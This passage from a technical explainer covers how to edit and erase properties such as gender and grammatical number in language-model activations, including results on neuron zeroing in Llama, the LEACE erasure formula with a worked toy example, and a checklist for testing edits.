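| 0 | 67.7% / 28.9% / 3.4% | 91.5% / 7.2% / 1.3% |
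| 10 | 63.6% / 26.4% / 10.0% | 90.1% / 7.9% / 2.0% |
| 50 | 47.0% / 23.8% / 29.2% | 79.9% / 12.4% / 7.8% |

With 10 units zeroed, the stereotyped answer lost three times as many percentage points as the factual one. With 50 zeroed, it lost less than twice as many, so the larger edit was less selective. Percentage points make the edit look more selective than it was, because the factual answers started close to 100%, where a large drop in odds is only a small drop in points. Zeroing 50 units cut the odds of the stereotyped answer by 58% and those of the factual answer by 63%.

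The edit also didn't make Llama choose the opposite gender more often on stereotype prompts. Nearly all of the lost probability went to neutral words. That may suit someone who wants less bias, but on factual prompts it makes the model less likely to use "she" for a woman.

The overlap extended beyond a few units. Veloso and Schütze also looked for circuits, which are sets of connections between components that reproduce most of the model's behaviour on a task. The circuit they found for predicting gender from stereotypes recovered all of Llama's performance on predicting gender from pronouns.

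A standard bias benchmark could have missed the damage. StereoSet gives each sentence a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated completion, but doesn't test factual gender. On its gender sentences, zeroing 50 units lowered the probability of the stereotype from 65.3% to 62.6%, which would look like a small improvement, although the change wasn't statistically significant. The main results don't include a comparison with zeroing random units, so they don't show how much of the factual loss is specific to these units rather than general damage.

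### Erasing a direction instead

Editing a direction can change every copy of a property while moving each one only slightly. In the toy model with 100 copies, lowering all of them by 2 lowers the average by 2. Editing only ten copies would require lowering each by 20 to get the same result, which makes the total squared change ten times as large. But a direction usually involves every neuron in the layer, so the edit can also affect any property that overlaps with it.

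Iterative nullspace projection finds such directions by training one probe after another. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the search with a formula. They proved that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when all the labels have the same average activation vector. Convex losses include the one that logistic regression minimizes. Among all linear edits that make the averages equal, allowing for a constant shift, theirs changes the activations least in mean squared distance:

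r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all activations. W rescales them so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated, P keeps only the directions that correlate with the labels, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The edit removes at most K − 1 directions for K labels, so at most 11 for twelve part-of-speech tags, whereas Elazar and colleagues deleted 264.

The earlier pair of neurons, y + n and n, shows why the rescaling matters. The best probe recovers the noun's number, y, by subtracting the second neuron's value from the first's.

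| Edit | Activations afterwards | Refitted linear probe | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | y + n, n | 100% | 0 |
| Delete the probe's direction | y/2 + n, y/2 + n | 69.1% | 0.5 |
| Delete the direction between the two averages | 0, n | 50% | 2 |
| LEACE | n, n | 50% | 1 |

Suppose one neuron's activation is y + n and a second neuron's is n, where y is a noun's grammatical number and n is an unrelated property, such as the noun's frequency. A linear probe can recover y by subtracting the second activation from the first, but deleting the probe's direction leaves half of y in each neuron. Deleting the direction between the average activations for singular and plural nouns removes y, but it also removes n from the first neuron. LEACE estimates y from both neurons and subtracts only that estimate, so the first neuron still carries n.

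The guarantee does not cover every classifier or every kind of text. Suppose that after erasure some direction is always 0 for singular nouns, while for plurals it is −1 three-quarters of the time and 3 the rest. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression cannot use the direction to tell singular from plural. Yet a rule that labels every value below −0.5 as plural is right 87.5% of the time, and a nonlinear probe could do better still. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the related point that scores measuring how well a probe ranks examples can stay above chance even when the averages match. The averages are also equal only on the kind of text used to compute them, as Punglia and colleagues' language-identity experiment illustrates.

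A later layer may be able to turn what remains back into a linear signal. To prevent this, Belrose and colleagues apply the formula at each layer in turn, a procedure they call concept scrubbing, and use it to measure how much language models rely on part of speech. Erasing a property this way still damages others that correlate with it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a variant, SPLINCE, that preserves the linear relation between the activations and one chosen label. An editor could use it to remove grammatical number while preserving tense, for example, but has to know in advance what to preserve.

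Erasure alone can't make a plural noun singular. The editor also has to add something, such as the difference between the average vectors for singular and plural nouns. Choosing neurons by hand makes more sense when a few of them control the output, as the tense neuron in the translation model seems to.

### Testing an edit

A single success rate says little about an edit to a redundant property. The following tests cover the main ways in which one can mislead:

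1. Plot the effect against the number of neurons edited, at several strengths. If zeroing does nothing but moving works, the model probably has other sources for the property. If only extreme values work, the edit may be overriding those sources by force.
2. Repeat the edit on random sets of the same size, and tune its strength for them as carefully as for the chosen neurons. If random sets do as well, the success says nothing about where the property is.
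3. Measure other properties on the same plot. These should include the word's meaning and any property that the edited one resembles, as factual gender resembles a stereotype. The best set size is often the one just before these losses start to rise faster than the intended effect.
4. Refit a probe for the original value, both at the edited layer and at later ones. Apply the same edit to singular and plural nouns first. If only the plurals are moved, the probe can recognize them by the edit itself. At the edited layer, neurons outside the set hold exactly what they did before, so the later layers show whether the old value survives the rest of the computation.
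5. Test on rephrased inputs, with synonyms, new subjects and different sentence structures. An edit to number should also change the verb after "the pilots" if the editor only ever tuned it on "the authors".
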